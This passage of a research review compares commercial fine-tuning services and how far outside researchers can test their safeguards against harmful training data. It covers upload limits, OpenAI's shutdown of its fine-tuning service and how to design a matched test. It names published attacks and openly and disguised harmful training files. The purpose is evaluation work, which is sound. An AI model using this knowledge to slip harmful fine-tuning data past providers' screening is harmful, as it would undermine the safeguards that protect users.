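In January 2025, OpenAI accepted training files of up to 8 GB, while Google's limit was 4 MB. A file of 5,000 examples fits into 4 MB only if the examples average fewer than about 800 characters. Halawi and colleagues trained on about 22 million tokens, which is far more than 4 MB of text unless most of it was repetition. A team with a large dataset for OpenAI would have had to shrink it for Google, so the two tests would no longer have been the same. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gave a limit of 512 MB per file.

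The services also offer different kinds of training. Besides supervised fine-tuning on example answers, Microsoft offers direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the customer supplies better and worse answers to the same request, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers. In May 2026, Microsoft's customers could use DPO on GPT-4o but not on GPT-4o mini. Yoon and colleagues' attack on GPT-4.1 depends on DPO, so nobody can repeat it on a model without that option.

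Even identical settings can produce different amounts of training. The learning rate controls how far each step of training moves the weights. Microsoft's customers set it as a multiple of the rate used in the model's original training. Outsiders generally don't know that rate, so a multiplier of 0.1 could mean much stronger training for one model than for another. Microsoft also uses low-rank adaptation, which adjusts only a small set of parameters, and a provider that adjusted more of them might get a different result from the same training file.

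Murphy and colleagues managed a comparison, but these limits and settings make the result easy to dispute, which may have discouraged other teams. The limits and settings are documented, but we are only inferring that they affected researchers' choices.

### What does a tester risk?

Providers can change their checks without notice, and comparing three companies takes longer than testing one. OpenAI seems to have tightened its screening for GPT-4 within about a month in late 2023. If a team had tested OpenAI before that change and Google after it, it might have mistaken a difference in dates for a difference between companies. Running all the tests in the same week avoids this problem, but the team needs its accounts, money and software ready at every provider at once.

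Testers can also lose their accounts for uploading forbidden data. A team that tests three providers puts three accounts at risk, and its colleagues may need those accounts for other research. On Bedrock, a tester may have to answer to two companies, because Amazon checks training data for Claude against Anthropic's terms. Permission from one provider doesn't cover the others, so OpenAI's agreement with Halawi's and Zhan's teams didn't protect them at Google or Amazon. These risks probably had some effect, but it is again an inference that they kept researchers from comparing providers.

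The invitations and free credits that some teams got from OpenAI also make comparisons less likely. A team can't spend OpenAI's credits on Vertex AI, and a company that invites outsiders to find faults in its own service has no reason to pay for a test of a competitor's.

### What did the researchers want to show?

Most of these researchers were asking questions they could answer by testing one provider. Murphy and colleagues similarly write that Halawi's and Davies's teams had earlier focused on how well an attack can evade detection, and Bowen's team on how vulnerability changes with model size.

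Davies and colleagues needed only one working demonstration to support their argument against checking examples one at a time, so a second one at Google would have added little. Bowen and colleagues needed models of many sizes, so they used 24 open models, which they could fine-tune without a provider's approval. Open models are also easier to work with, and Murphy and colleagues' jobs on them took about 15 minutes each.

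Academic rewards probably also discourage comparisons. A new attack is usually easier to publish than a repeated measurement, even if customers would learn more from the measurement. Both studies that tested services beyond OpenAI's fit this pattern. Kazdan's and Murphy's teams each introduced a new attack and used several services to show how widely it worked. No author gives career incentives as a reason, and the pattern would look the same if researchers found new attacks more interesting.

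The lack of good alternatives is enough to explain why so few studies from 2023 and early 2024 compared providers. By the time of the later studies, other services were open and a single job cost less than $100, so the main reason seems to be the research questions those studies chose.

### Why did OpenAI close its service?

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out the closure in three steps. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. From 2 July, the same applied to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027.

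The page gives no reason for the decision, but Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. OpenAI also wrote that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had apparently stopped investing in the service some time before. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only o4-mini and versions of GPT-4.1 could still be fine-tuned, and those models date from April 2025. Another developer suspected that OpenAI was short of computing power.

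Neither OpenAI's notice nor the passages Sawers quotes mention misuse or the published attacks. The timing doesn't suggest an emergency either. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster when safety or compliance requires it, but it gave active fine-tuning customers eight months. It had also widened access in August 2024, several months after Halawi and colleagues reported their attack. The expense of screening and testing customers' models may have made a shrinking service harder to justify, though this is speculation.

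The closure makes most repeat tests impossible. A group that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model before May 2026 can't check any of the published results on OpenAI's service. The 60-day rule is especially hard on researchers, who tend to train models for a paper and then stop using them. A team that finished its experiments in 2025 and left its models idle had lost access by July.

Old models are also being withdrawn. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on 23 October 2026, including all those trained by Qi's, Zhan's, Pelrine's and Halawi's teams. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with customers' fine-tuned copies, on 14 January 2027. A researcher who trains one of these models on the last permitted day will have about a week to query it. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to replace all four, but according to Sawers, the company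 won't add new models to the fine-tuning platform. Outside researchers therefore won't be able to find out whether OpenAI's checks would have worked on a newer model.

### Which services still accept jobs in late 2026?

The table shows who can probably still start a fine-tuning job on a text model in December 2026.

| Service | Who can start a job | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini uncertain |
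| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Customers generally | Gemini 3.8 Flash; possibly some Gemini 2.5 models |
| Amazon Bedrock | Customers generally | Amazon's Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI's models | Existing customers | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions; o4-mini |
| Microsoft Foundry, GPT-5 | Invited customers | GPT-5, with reinforcement fine-tuning only |
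| Microsoft Foundry, open models | Customers generally, in preview | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b |

Google has been the clearest case of limited access to fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026. Earlier, in a forum post titled *Allowlist request*, a customer asked Google for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because only Gemini 2.5 models appeared in the tuning menu.

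Of the text models that Amazon Bedrock listed for fine-tuning at the end of July, AWS's rules now allow new jobs only on Amazon's own Nova models, which none of the eight studies tested. The list, in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, also included Claude 3 Haiku, in a single US region, and several of Meta's Llama models. But AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules out new fine-tuning jobs on any model in the "Legacy" stage. Haiku entered that stage in the region on 10 March 2026 and reached its end there on 10 September. The last tunable Llama models became Legacy on 30 September. Sawers wrote in May that Bedrock still offered fine-tuning of Claude, but by AWS's rules it had stopped accepting new Claude jobs in March.

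Unless AWS has added another Claude model since July, Anthropic probably no longer has a model that the public can fine-tune. A new test of Bedrock would be easier to interpret in one respect, because Amazon both develops the Nova models and runs the service.

Microsoft has kept OpenAI's older models tunable for longer than OpenAI has. On Microsoft's blog in February, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Microsoft would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April. A customer's failed GPT-4o mini job at OpenAI in May suggests that OpenAI hadn't fully stopped by then, so the table marks these models as uncertain.

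By June, Microsoft was promising existing customers that they could train these models until at least April 2027, later than it had promised in February. Everyone else could train them only until the base models retired, which Microsoft had scheduled for October 2026. GPT-5 is open to customers Microsoft invites. In November, the company also began a public preview of what it calls Programmed Training (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Customers write the training procedure, and Microsoft runs it on its hardware. A provider may find this harder to supervise than a file of examples, because the procedure also affects what the model learns.

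According to the February post, hundreds of customers had fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through Microsoft. None of the eight studies tested this service, which is a real gap.

### What would a matched comparison need to hold fixed?

Ideally, a comparison would use the same model on both services, so that any difference came from the provider. OpenAI and Microsoft both offer the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025, and an organisation with active accounts at both can still train it on both until 6 January. Llama 3.3 70B would have allowed a similar comparison between Microsoft and Amazon until Amazon stopped accepting jobs for it on Bedrock in September.

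When the models differ, as they must between Google and Amazon, a test measures the model and the provider's safeguards together. The result is still useful to customers, who can't buy one without the other. But the tester should measure each model's harmful-answer rate before training as well as after.

Every service has to receive the same training files, so the files must fit the smallest upload limit and use a kind of training that every service offers. The set should include openly harmful data, disguised harmful data, and harmless data to measure false refusals. If the tester revises a file after a refusal, every service should get the same number of revisions, and the tester should report results for the original files separately. Otherwise the comparison partly measures how hard the tester tried at each company.

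The amount of training should match too. Using the same settings doesn't guarantee this, so a tester could include a harmless task in every file and check that each model has learned it about equally well. The dates, account type, test requests and their wording, system prompt and judge also need to be the same. For each job, the tester should record whether the service accepted it, at which stage it stopped and what reason the provider gave.

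A tester needs several files of each kind, because a service might accept or refuse any one file for an accidental reason. With 20 different files of one kind, a tester would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between a service that accepts 90% of them and one that accepts 50%. Testing three kinds of data on three services would take 180 jobs, which at $50 each would cost at most about $9,000.
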